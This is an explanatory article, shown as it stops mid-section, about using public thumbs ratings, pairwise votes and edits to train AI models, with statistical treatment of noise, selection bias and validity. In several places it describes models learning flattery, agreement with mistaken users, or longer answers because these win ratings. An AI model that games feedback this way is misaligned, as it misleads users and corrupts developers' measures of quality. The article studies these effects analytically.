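# Public Feedback as a Training Signal for AI Alignment: How Reliable It Is and How to Judge It

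## How public reactions to AI models become training data

Public feedback consists of ordinary people's reactions to an AI model's answers, such as a thumbs-up, a heart, a vote for the better of two answers, or a correction typed over the model's text. Developers train later models on these reactions, usually together with the judgments of raters, whom they recruit, instruct and pay. The aim is alignment, which here means that a model behaves as the people using it want. Public feedback costs little, arrives in large amounts and comes from the people the model is meant to serve. But participants choose whether to react, nobody has told them what counts as a good answer, and some click carelessly or to cause trouble.

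Suppose someone asks ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, how long to roast a chicken and taps thumbs-down because the time it gives is too short. The app then lets them select an issue from a list, according to OpenAI's reporting instructions. Under the policy in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the entire conversation, even if the person has opted out of training. When someone clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down in Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, detached from the user's ID, and may also train on it.

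A single thumbs-up or thumbs-down does not change the model by itself. The developer combines many ratings into a reward signal, which is a rule for scoring answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that developers then give the model a prompt, score its answers with several reward signals, and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI added thumbs ratings as one of those signals in an April 2025 update. Before a release, a small group of users also tries the candidate model, and the company looks at their thumbs ratings among other measures. Thumbs ratings can therefore affect both the training and the test that follows it, so the test may miss a flaw in what they measure because it relies partly on the same kind of rating.

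### Thumbs, votes, edits and complaints

Thumbs, votes and emoji are explicit feedback because people use them to rate something deliberately. Edits and follow-up messages are implicit feedback, from which the developer infers a rating.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down reflects how one answer compared with what the user happened to expect. A rater instead follows written guidelines and rates every answer on a list, whether or not they like it. A thumbs-down from the public may mean that the answer got a fact wrong or just that its tone was irritating, and the developer often cannot tell which. But Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that raters who follow guidelines may miss what everyday users care about. This seems right, because users know what they wanted to find out, while raters have to guess.

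Emoji reactions give even less information. Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold an answer to leave a heart, which happens on about one message in a thousand. Han and colleagues assigned a 1 to each answer that received a heart and a 0 to every other answer, so nearly all of the zeros come from users who didn't react rather than users who disliked the answer.

A pairwise vote is a choice of the better of two answers to the same prompt. The best-known source of such votes is Chatbot Arena, a free public site later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, which Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe in *Chatbot Arena*. A visitor types their own prompt, and two models picked by the site answer side by side with their names hidden. The visitor can keep chatting with both before voting for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". The names appear only after the vote. According to LMArena's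 *FAQ*, votes cast with the names showing do not count towards the ranking, and one person may vote as often as they like. The site draws a new pair of models after each vote, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*.

Chiang and colleagues asked visitors to their site to compare pairs of answers because they saw no way to hold so many different people to one grading scale, whereas anyone can say which of two answers they like better. Raters compare pairs too, but each rater compares many more. By January 2024 the site had about 243,000 votes from some 90,000 people, or fewer than three each. Anthropic's widely used set of rater judgments, which Chiang and colleagues list for comparison, has about 339,000 conversations from 143 people, or some 2,400 each. A developer can learn a good deal about how careful a rater is from 2,400 judgments, but with only three must mostly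 guess. The site's voters also selected themselves. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that the data reflect people's decisions first to visit the site and then to vote.

Besides using these votes to rank models, Arena shares some user feedback with developers "to help them build better models", according to its *How It Works*. Developers who test an unreleased model on the site get the conversation data for the same purpose, under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. Arena also publishes part of its data, and *mR3* (2025) used one release of about 140,000 votes to train models that score answers. A tenth of that release is in Polish, more than is in Russian or Chinese, an imbalance that can occur when participants select themselves.

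Arena's "both are bad" button records a judgment of quality, as a thumbs-down does, so its use over time can be compared with votes for the better model. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Within the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. The rise also appeared within individual voters and remained after controlling for the prompts. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. People had become harder to please without changing their minds about which model was better. Thumbs probably behave the same way, though Chen and colleagues did not study them. If so, a thumbs-down from 2024 reflects a stricter standard than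 one from 2023.

Edits come from writing and coding assistants, where people correct the model's output so they can use it. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) draws several kinds of evidence from each edit. The corrected text serves as an example to imitate and as the preferred version in a comparison with the model's original, and the amount of correction serves as a score. Getting feedback this specific from raters would cost more. But people edit to finish their work rather than to grade the model, so someone has to choose rules for turning their actions into labels. In a code-completion experiment in RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment*, pressing Tab counts as accepting a suggestion, and not pressing it within ten seconds counts as rejecting it. A programmer who is still reading the suggestion after ten seconds is therefore recorded as having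 rejected it. Cursor, which makes a code editor, tracks whether the model's edits are still in the codebase later on, which takes longer to measure.

Developers can also find feedback in the messages people type after a model responds. "No, I meant the oven temperature" is both a complaint and a correction, but developers have to recognise it as feedback first, which they don't have to do with a rater's form. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) searched two large chat logs for such messages. Training on what the complaints contained helped on short test questions but not on longer, harder ones.

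### From clicks to a changed model

For votes between two answers, the usual starting point is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Give each answer a score, s. The chance that answer A beats answer B is then the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Fitting the formula to data means finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable.

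The predicted vote depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the prediction unchanged, so pairwise votes cannot show whether both answers were excellent or both were dreadful. A "both are bad" button does record that information, but it is often lost when the votes are processed. For example, *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which AI agents trained language models and then improved them with public votes, counts "both are bad" as half a win for each side, the same as a tie.

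Training a model requires a score for any answer, including answers nobody has voted on, whereas a leaderboard needs only one score per model. A reward model supplies these scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard method. The developer takes a language model, adds a final layer that outputs a single number, and trains it on pairs of answers to score the winner above the loser, using the Bradley-Terry formula to measure the error in each prediction. The finished reward model then scores new answers from the model in training, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting far from where it started, because the reward model is accurate only on answers resembling those it learned from. A modest number of votes can therefore steer a model's answers to questions no participant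 asked, extending the voters' habits as well as their good sense.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that, for the training problem just described, the reward and the best possible model determine each other. Apart from a constant that is the same for every answer to a given prompt, an answer's score is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the constant cancels, and the developer can put the log ratios into the formula and train the language model directly on the votes. Each vote raises the probability of the winning answer and lowers that of the losing one, and the change is largest when the model had scored the losing answer higher.

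A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer, so DPO, which needs pairs of answers, cannot use it directly, but Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) can. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, named the method after two psychologists who found that people judge gains and losses against a reference point. Like DPO, KTO uses the log ratio between an answer's probability under the model being trained and its probability under the starting model. It compares this ratio with a reference point, which is roughly how far the model has moved from the starting model on answers in general. Training pushes the ratio above that point for answers marked good and below it for answers marked bad, and the push weakens when the ratio is already far from the point in either direction.

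On models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO did as well as DPO or better. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with KTO remained competitive even after the researchers discarded up to 90% of the good examples, which matters for feedback where either thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings are scarce. However, Ethayarajh and colleagues made their single labels from pairwise data, calling winners good and losers bad. Their tests show that KTO can learn from single labels, but not whether the public's ratings are good ones. They recommend KTO for single labels and for pairs with a lot of noise or contradiction, and DPO for cleaner pairs. Part of the reason is that KTO learns little from an answer marked good if the model gives it a very low probability. Such a mark may well be a mistake, but KTO also learns little from correct marks that are hard to fit.

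### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Suppose 70% of participants truly prefer answer A to answer B, and some of them hit the wrong button. Call the share of wrong clicks e and the true preference p. Votes for A then come from people who prefer A and click correctly, (1 − e)p, and from people who prefer B and slip, e(1 − p). Together that makes

observed share for A = e + (1 − 2e)p

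If 70% of people prefer A (p = 0.70) and 20% of clicks are wrong (e = 0.20), A's observed share is 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.62. A still wins, but its lead over an even split falls from 20 points to 12. Putting A's share two standard errors above 50% takes about 25 votes when every click is correct and about 70 with the wrong clicks, or 2.8 times as many. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) finds the same factor for trained models. Its bound on the error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e), so the number of votes needed to compensate grows by the square of that.

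This error is random, and a developer can tolerate it, although it distorts the strength of a preference. A model trained on the 62% would learn a score gap of 0.49 instead of the true 0.85, and *ROPO* (2024) proves that standard DPO has this distortion. A developer who knows e can correct for it, and Chowdhury and colleagues built a version of DPO that does so by subtracting the expected contribution of the wrong clicks. The votes carry no information only when e is 0.5, which makes each vote a coin toss. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), values of e between 0.05 and 0.2 cover most real preference data.

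This assumes that voters' mistakes affect every pair of answers equally. Suppose instead that 15 of every 100 voters always pick the longer answer without reading much of either. The other 85 read both, and 55% of them prefer the shorter one. The shorter answer gets 0.85 × 0.55, or about 47% of the vote on average, so it usually loses even though most people who read both answers preferred it. With 100 votes, it would still win about one time in four by luck, but with 10,000 it would almost never win. Because the error is systematic, collecting more votes only makes the wrong result look more certain.

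Against a true preference of 55% for the shorter answer, a bloc of just over 9% that always votes for the longer one is enough to reverse the result. If the same 15 voters had clicked at random instead, the shorter answer would have won with 54%. Correcting for random slips makes the error slightly worse, because the correction widens whatever lead the data already show. A developer who knew that 15% of voters were not reading, and assumed they were clicking at random, would set e at 0.075. The corrected estimate for the shorter answer would then move from 47% to 46%, further from the true 55%.

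Bias toward longer answers is a real concern when votes are used for training. In the first round of *RSI Arena*, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. It won 57% when the two answers were nearly equal in length and 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. Huang and colleagues then gave each of ten AI agents the 213 to 276 votes on its own model and three days to train a better one. Nine used direct preference optimization (DPO) or a closely related method. Eight of the ten models narrowed the gap with a reference model, even after a statistical adjustment for length and formatting. The model that improved most had been giving very short answers, and its median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens (words or pieces of words). No agent trained for the extra days without the votes, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the feedback.

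That model was probably both learning a bias and fixing a fault. A fifth of its earlier answers had been under 150 characters, and people who wanted more than that had a fair complaint. Another model gained nearly 100 rating points while the length of its answers hardly changed. The 72% figure does not distinguish voters who wanted the extra detail from voters who were impressed by how detailed the answer looked.

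Anyone deciding whether to train on public feedback needs to find out what kind of error it contains and whether that error varies with something training can change. People may favour the answer on the left, but if the site assigns sides at random, this bias affects every model equally and becomes random error. If people become harsher from one year to the next, that doesn't affect a comparison between two versions judged in the same month, but it ruins a comparison between last year's ratings and this year's. A preference for longer answers is a worse problem because length is part of the answer itself. Randomizing sides or comparing ratings from the same month doesn't remove this bias, and a model can learn to exploit it by writing more.

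## Estimating who gives feedback and who stays silent

The calculations so far have counted only the people who voted. Most people who read a model's answer never rate it, and their silence can distort the ratings more than careless clicks do. For example, people annoyed by an answer may be more likely to rate it than people satisfied with it. Ratings are then missing not at random, meaning that whether someone rates an answer depends on the rating they would have given.

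### How many conversations get a rating

How often users rate answers varies widely between products. In 2022 Meta opened a research chatbot, BlenderBot 3, to the public. According to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), 31% of the users who agreed to share their conversations gave at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and 19% of their conversations contained one. They rated about 5% of answers, 2.6% with a thumbs-up and 2.2% with a thumbs-down. People who agree to share their conversations are probably more eager than most to help.

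People who are trying to get work done rate answers far less often. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's own engineers use. The 372 developers held about 6,300 conversations and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in about 120 of them, or 2%. The rate per turn was 0.6%. Nam and colleagues attribute the low rate to people's unwillingness to interrupt their work. Hearts on Meta's main chatbot are rarer still, at one message in a thousand. The reaction rate per answer differs about fiftyfold across these three products, so an AI developer can't assume that another company's rate applies to its own product.

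A developer also can't assume that volunteered ratings lean negative. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use Claude, draws on 563,612 thumbs ratings from October 2024 to November 2025, and 79.8% of them were thumbs-up. The monthly share of thumbs-up ratings rose from 73% in December 2024 to 84% in October 2025. Claude may have improved, but the mix of rated conversations also changed. The share about software fell, while the share about several personal subjects rose. According to the study, people may rate mainly the answers they found very good or very bad. The study does not report what share of conversations got a rating.

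### Who takes part

Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 for *Constraining Participation*. Daily users were more likely than occasional users to rate answers with a thumbs up or down, and people who had used other AI tools were more likely to write comments, though both links were weak. Among the 78 who had given no feedback through the app, the most common reason, given by about a third, was that they hadn't known they could. Silence therefore doesn't always reflect a user's opinion of the answer. Making the button easier to find may also change who responds, and so change the average rating even if the model stays the same.

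Three-quarters of the respondents had given thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, but that figure is weak evidence about users in general. Cooper and Zafiroglu recruited partly on forums for AI enthusiasts, asked some recruits about feedback before admitting them, and say that their sample represents no wider group. In-app ratings also leave out people who gave up on ChatGPT after a run of bad answers, and surveys of current users miss them too.

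Arena's voters are even harder to describe. Chen and colleagues counted 491,867 voter identifiers in the site's log from May 2023 to August 2024. Each identifier comes from a network address, so one person may have several, and people in an office may share one. The log records the language of each prompt but not the voter's age, sex or occupation. Chiang and colleagues report that 77% of the conversations up to January 2024 were in English and 5% in Chinese. At the end of 2024, *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* noted that nobody had yet studied the incentives or behaviour of the average user on such a site.

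Participation in the log is uneven, with the busiest 1% of identifiers casting 22% of the votes on pairs of models with fixed versions. Experienced voters are also harsher. Among votes cast in the same month, those from identifiers with at least ten earlier votes were 2.6 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad". Leaving out the busiest 1% barely changed the rise in harshness that Chen and colleagues measured, so their finding doesn't depend on a few enthusiasts. But if a reward model is trained on every vote equally, someone who votes 200 times has 200 times as much influence as someone who votes once. Developers can prevent this by giving each person the same total weight, divided among their votes, provided they can tell who cast which votes.

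Volunteer projects show who gives feedback without pay. OpenAssistant asked the public to write and rate conversations for a free training dataset, and about 13,500 people contributed in 35 languages. Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues (2023) surveyed the volunteers for *OpenAssistant Conversations*, their paper on the project. Of those who answered, 89% were men and the median age was 26, so a project can evidently attract people from all over the world who are still much alike.

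Even a very large sample can overrepresent some groups. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analyzes about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, collected through a game-like website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Most visitors who filled in the optional survey were men, had been to college, and were in their twenties or thirties. If young educated men choose differently from other people, collecting another 40 million decisions from the same kind of visitor would not correct the result.

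### What silence does to an average

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out how large this error is in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data* (2018). Applied to thumbs, Meng's formula gives the gap between the average among rated conversations and the average among all conversations:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of conversations with a rating, σ is the standard deviation of user satisfaction across all conversations, and ρ is the correlation between having a rating and user satisfaction.

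The formula follows from the definition of a correlation. Each conversation gets one score of 1 if it has a rating and 0 if not, and a second score of 1 if it satisfied the user and 0 if not. The covariance of the two scores equals f times the error. It also equals ρ times the two standard deviations, √(f(1 − f)) and σ. Equating the two expressions and dividing by f gives Meng's formula, which is exact for any set of honest ratings, whatever made people respond.

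Suppose a model has 100,000 conversations and satisfies the user in 80% of them. Satisfied users rate 0.5% of the time and dissatisfied users 5%. That gives 400 thumbs-up and 1,000 thumbs-down, so only 29% of the ratings are positive, 51 percentage points below the true satisfaction rate. The share of conversations rated, f, is 0.014, so √((1−f)/f) is 8.4. The standard deviation of satisfaction, σ, is 0.4, so the correlation between being satisfied and leaving a rating, ρ, is about −0.15. That correlation would count as weak in most research, but the low response rate multiplies its effect by more than eight.

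The example is plausible. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system where 34% of ratings were positive but the estimated true share was 83%, though that estimate comes from a statistical correction.

The usual formula gives 1,400 ratings a margin of error of about 2.4 points, but the 29% is 51 points below the true 80%. One conversation picked at random would be a better guide. It would score either 0% or 100%, and its typical distance from the true figure is σ, or 40 points. In general, self-selected ratings are about as informative as f / ((1 − f)ρ²) random answers, which here comes to 0.6. The number of ratings isn't in this expression, so if traffic grew tenfold and people kept the same habits, the developer would have 14,000 ratings and the same 51-point error.

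Much smaller differences in how often people rate can still bias the average. If satisfied users rated 1.34% of the time and dissatisfied users 1.64%, ρ would be only −0.01, but the average would be off by 3.4 points, and the 1,400 ratings would be about as accurate as 140 random answers. Random selection avoids this problem because it typically keeps ρ within about 0.003 of zero for 100,000 conversations.

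Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States made the same error on a national scale. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimated US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three of them with official counts of people who had received a first dose. By May 2021, a survey run through Facebook with about 250,000 answers a week was 17 percentage points too high, and a Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 answers every two weeks was 14 points too high. A poll by Axios and Ipsos had only about 1,000 answers a week, but it used a panel that Ipsos had recruited at random, and it stayed close to the official figure. In April, the Facebook survey's estimate was only about as accurate as one from 10 randomly chosen people. Bradley and colleagues could calculate this because health authorities had counted the vaccinations, but there is no official count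 of satisfied chatbot users.

### When the error changes what a model learns

Training needs to know which answers are better, so a wrong average does no harm if it leaves the order intact. Whether it does depends on how readily satisfied and dissatisfied users respond:

odds of a thumbs-up among ratings = odds of satisfaction × (response rate of satisfied users / response rate of dissatisfied users)

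In the example, the odds of satisfaction are 80 to 20, or 4, and the response ratio is 0.1. Multiplying them gives the odds of a thumbs-up, which are 0.4, or about 29%. The table adds two more models, each with 100,000 conversations.

| Model | Users satisfied | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Positive ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 0.5% | 5% | 400 | 1,000 | 29% |
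| Improved | 85% | 0.5% | 5% | 425 | 750 | 36% |
| Flattering | 75% | 1.5% | 5% | 1,125 | 1,250 | 47% |

The improved model rightly scores higher than the original, because people rate both in the same way. The flattering model satisfies the fewest users but gets the highest score, because the users it satisfies are three times as likely to click. It would still outscore the improved model if it satisfied only 66% of its users.

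Claude's 80% thumbs-up share is, by itself, weak evidence of how many users are satisfied. Under the same formula, if dissatisfied users were ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, about 98% of users would be satisfied. If satisfied users were three times as likely to respond, the figure would be 57%.

This problem affects a reward model's score for every answer. If a developer trains the model to tell thumbs-up from thumbs-down, it learns the log odds of a thumbs-up, which equal the log odds of satisfaction plus the logarithm of the response ratio. When the ratio is the same for every answer to a prompt, the second term cancels when training compares two answers. But if praise makes satisfied users more likely to click, the ratio is higher for answers that contain praise, and training will systematically favour praise even where it satisfies nobody more.

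Treating silence as a negative rating, as Han and colleagues did with hearts, makes the problem worse. A reward model trained this way learns the share of users who are satisfied multiplied by the rate at which satisfied users click. If thumbs-up are counted as hearts, this product is 0.40%, 0.43% and 1.13% for the three models in the table. Raising satisfaction by five percentage points increases the score by only about 6%, while the flattering model scores more than two and a half times as high as the improved model because its satisfied users click more often.

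The tripled response rate is invented, and nobody seems to have published separate response rates for satisfied and dissatisfied chatbot users. Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and that people often leave one to end a chat warmly. Satisfied users are probably less likely to leave a heart for a correct answer about tax law than in those conversations.

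Pairwise votes are probably less biased by who stays silent. The formula still applies, but the ratio compares people who prefer answer A with people who prefer answer B. Both groups have seen both answers and, on a site like Arena, came to compare models, so they have less reason to differ in how often they vote. They may still differ from people who never visit the site.

### Weighting by topic, response rate and person

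The simplest correction is to reweight by topic, which statisticians call post-stratification. Suppose 80,000 conversations are about coding, where 90% of users are satisfied and 1% leave a rating. Another 20,000 are about relationships, where 60% are satisfied and 6% leave a rating. Each topic gets 720 thumbs-up, out of 800 ratings for coding and 1,200 for relationships, so 72% of all ratings are positive. The developer knows how many conversations each topic had, so it can weight coding's 90% by 0.8 and relationships' 60% by 0.2. This gives 84%, the true satisfaction rate across all the conversations.

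Reweighting by topic corrects the estimate only if satisfied and dissatisfied users respond at the same rate within each topic. In the example with 400 thumbs-up and 1,000 thumbs-down, if the topics were all alike, the corrected figure would still be 29% thumbs-up. In training, reweighting gives underrepresented topics their proper share of influence, but it doesn't change which answers get better ratings within a topic.

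Inverse-probability weighting is more general. It divides each rating by the user's chance of responding, so that the rating also represents similar users who stayed silent. A thumbs-up from a user with a 0.5% chance of responding counts 200 times, and a thumbs-down from a user with a 5% chance counts 20 times. The 400 thumbs-up then represent 80,000 conversations and the 1,000 thumbs-down represent 20,000, which recovers the true 80%. In training, the same weights multiply each rating's effect on the model.

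The probabilities are hard to estimate. A developer can estimate how response rates vary with things it records for everyone, such as topic or frequency of use, but it doesn't know which silent users were satisfied. If it guesses that dissatisfied users are five times as likely to respond, the estimate for the example is 67%, and if it guesses twenty times, the estimate is 89%. The method also requires everyone to have some chance of responding. Weighting can't recover the opinions of people who don't know the button exists, unless they resemble people who do.

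Developers can also weight people rather than conversations, so that the participants match a population. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) used sortition, the selection by lot used in citizens' assemblies. The study started with 1,394 raters from PRISM, a public dataset that records who made each judgment. An algorithm then set up a lottery over panels of 145 raters that roughly matched US adults on seven characteristics: ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Among all such lotteries, it chose the one that gave the rater least likely to be selected the highest possible chance.

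Sana and colleagues trained one model only on the judgments of a single panel drawn this way, a second on everybody's judgments weighted by each person's chance of selection, and a third on everybody's judgments without weights. They compared the models using 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers. The panel's model beat the unweighted model 62% of the time, and the weighted model beat the unweighted model 52% of the time, where 50% would be a draw.

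The 52% is probably the better guide to what representation achieves. Sana and colleagues prove that their weighting gives the same training objective as the average over all the panels the lottery could draw. Both methods therefore target the same population, and the panel's larger lead needs another explanation. They drew only one panel, which may have been lucky. Its dataset was also a tenth the size of the full one, so with equal training time its model was trained on each judgment about twenty times instead of twice. Training the panel's model for fewer steps narrowed its lead slightly but did not change the order. Even the 52% may not be due to representation alone, because the weighted version also stopped people with many judgments from counting for more.

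Matching a panel to a population on measured characteristics has limits, too. The panel resembled US adults on seven characteristics, but only 56 of its 145 members took part from the United States. The method also assumes that people who take part think like people of the same age, education and other characteristics who don't. Both large vaccine surveys were weighted to match the population on characteristics such as age and sex, but their estimates were still off by 14 and 17 points. Matching also requires information about the raters, which PRISM's raters gave in a questionnaire but people who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down have not.

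### Adding outside knowledge of response rates

Ratings alone cannot reveal how many users were satisfied. A developer who receives 400 thumbs-up and 1,000 thumbs-down from 100,000 conversations has only these counts to estimate three unknowns: the share of users who were satisfied, the response rate of satisfied users, and the response rate of dissatisfied users. The data fit 80% satisfaction if satisfied users respond at a rate of 0.5% and dissatisfied users at 5%. They fit equally well with 50% satisfaction and rates of 0.8% and 2%, or 20% satisfaction and rates of 2% and 1.25%. No statistical method can distinguish between these possibilities without further information.

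Morandi and Viswanathan tested how much such information helps. They took 20,000 answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored each answer, and counted a score of 7 or more out of 10 as satisfactory. By that measure, 62.5% of the answers were satisfactory. Software sorted about half of the prompts into 18 topics and discarded the rest as too unusual to group. They then hid the scores and simulated users who responded at different rates in different topics, with dissatisfied users up to 1, 3, 10 or 30 times as likely to respond as satisfied ones.

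Their best method estimates satisfaction and both response rates for all topics at once, so the estimates for topics with few ratings also use data from the other topics. It starts from rough estimates that about 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to. The table gives the errors in percentage points.

| Highest response ratio, dissatisfied to satisfied | Error of the raw average | Error after correction |
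|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 to 1 | 18.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 to 1 | 36.3 | 7.7 |
| 30 to 1 | 43.0 | 12.9 |

The correction helps a great deal when dissatisfied users respond more, but otherwise it makes the estimate worse by correcting for a bias that isn't there. (The paper's abstract gives the raw error as 25 to 43 points, but the lowest figure in its results is 2.5.) At a ratio of 10 to 1, four similar models without the two starting beliefs were off by 22 to 33 points, and inverse-probability weighting based on topic was off by 25. Extra complexity didn't help on its own. One model that assumed the same response rates in every topic overestimated satisfaction at 85%.

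These results probably overstate how well the method works, because its starting assumptions were close to the truth. The simulation drew each topic's basic response rate from between 2% and 12%, which averages exactly the 7% that the method assumed. Even so, at 10 to 1 the method gave a range of 38% to 72%. Over 50 repeats, the range always contained the true figure, but it typically spanned 40 points, which is far too wide to distinguish a model that satisfies 80% of users from one that satisfies 85%.

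For a real product, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest taking the starting beliefs from the feedback dashboard. They set the response rate of satisfied users at twice the number of thumbs-up per conversation, and the response ratio at the number of thumbs-down per thumbs-up. Both rules assume that half of all users are satisfied. With 400 thumbs-up and 1,000 thumbs-down, the rules give 0.8% and 2.5. Those values imply that 50% of users are satisfied, as assumed, but the true figure in that example was 80%. Morandi and Viswanathan say the beliefs are wide enough to allow for such errors, but they checked this only for satisfaction between 30% and 70%. A developer can avoid the assumption by asking a random sample of users, including those who never click, whether the answer satisfied them.

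## Checking what a vote or a thumbs-up measures

Even if every user rated every answer, a developer would still have to work out what the ratings measure. Suppose a user asks how long to roast a chicken and gives the answer a thumbs-up because it is friendly and easy to follow, although the cooking time is too short. The rating correctly shows that the user was pleased. It misleads the developer only if they treat it as a sign that the answer was right.

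Researchers call a measurement valid if it tracks what people take it to measure. A thumbs-up can be a valid measure of pleasure but not of accuracy. To test validity, a developer compares the reactions with something that doesn't depend on them. A positive reaction can mean at least six things, and each needs its own comparison.

| What the reaction may mean | What to compare it with |
|---|---|
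| The answer was correct | A known right answer, or an expert's check |
| The answer was useful | Whether the user finished the task, for example whether the code ran |
| The answer was pleasant to read | Separate labels for tone, length and formatting |
| The answer was funny | Separate labels for jokes and playfulness |
| The model did something it should have refused | A separate judgment of whether the request was acceptable |
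| The model agreed with the user | Ratings of the same answer by people who hold the opposite view |

These meanings overlap, since correct answers tend to be more useful. A developer therefore needs to compare answers on several qualities at once, to see which quality still predicts the reaction when the others are held fixed.

### Comparing votes with separate labels

Reasons supplied after a vote are weak evidence of why people voted as they did. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) gave GPT-4o 18,319 pairs of answers from Arena and asked it why a person might have preferred the winner. Clarity came up for 48% of the votes, thoroughness for 39% and accuracy for 29%. When 50 recruited raters chose from a list of possible reasons, they picked GPT-4o's more than 70% of the time. But the raters, like GPT-4o, knew which answer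 had won, so they were explaining a result rather than predicting it, and it is easy to think of a plausible reason for almost any vote.

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, kept the labels separate from the votes. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each pair of answers and decided which one showed more of a trait, such as politeness, or that the trait didn't apply. It did this for 40 traits. The researchers then counted how often the label and the vote picked the same answer. If the two had nothing to do with each other, they would agree half the time, so the researchers rescaled the agreement to run from −1 to 1:

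κ = 2 × agreement − 1

A trait's strength is κ multiplied by the share of pairs where the trait applied, which keeps rare traits from dominating the list. On Arena, the more offensive answer won 87% of the time, which gives a κ of 0.74. But one answer was more offensive than the other in only 70 of 10,000 pairs, so the strength is 0.005. The answer with more structured formatting won 62% of the time, but formatting differed in 7,082 pairs, so its strength was 0.17, the highest of any trait.

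Findeis and colleagues applied the method to three datasets. The Arena data are English conversations from June to August 2024. MultiPref contains judgments by expert and non-expert raters, and PRISM contains raters' conversations about controversial subjects. The table converts κ back into the share of votes won by the answer with more of each trait.

| The answer that... | Arena, public votes | MultiPref, raters | PRISM, raters |
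|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | 58% | 68% | 64% |
| is more factually correct | 68% | 76% | 76% |
| is more polite | 51% | 71% | 63% |
| includes more ethical considerations | 49% | 66% | 64% |
| refuses to answer | 13% | 59% | 34% |
| agrees with the user even when the user is wrong | 65% | 32% | 46% |

Raters favoured politeness and ethical caveats, but these made almost no difference to votes on Arena. Arena's voters strongly disfavoured refusals and favoured answers that agreed with a mistaken user, although each of these traits applied in fewer than one Arena pair in ten. They also favoured long answers less than the raters did, so a preference for length isn't unique to the public.

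The datasets differ in their questions as well as their voters. A caveat about ethics may improve an answer about abortion but clutter one about spreadsheets, and PRISM has many more questions on topics like abortion. Isolating the effect of who votes requires different people to judge the same pairs, as in MultiPref, where two experts and two non-experts judged each one. By the same conversion, the more verbose answer won about 66% of the experts' votes, only slightly less than the 69% it won among non-experts.

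The reassuring result in the row for factual correctness relies on some of the least reliable labels. Two of the researchers labelled 101 Arena pairs by hand for ten traits. When they and Gemini both saw a difference, they agreed 95% of the time on which answer was more verbose, but only 64% of the time on which was more correct. Arena's voters agreed with Gemini about correctness slightly more often, 68% of the time. The check was small, but it suggests that Gemini and the voters may both have been responding to something other than correctness. Confident, well-formatted answers also tended to be labelled more correct. Questions with known answers would be a better test.

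### Adjusting for length and formatting

Arena's researchers dealt with the influence of style by adjusting the rankings. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) controls for the length of an answer and for its Markdown, the simple markup that produces headings, lists and bold text. Such a control adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B) + b × d)))

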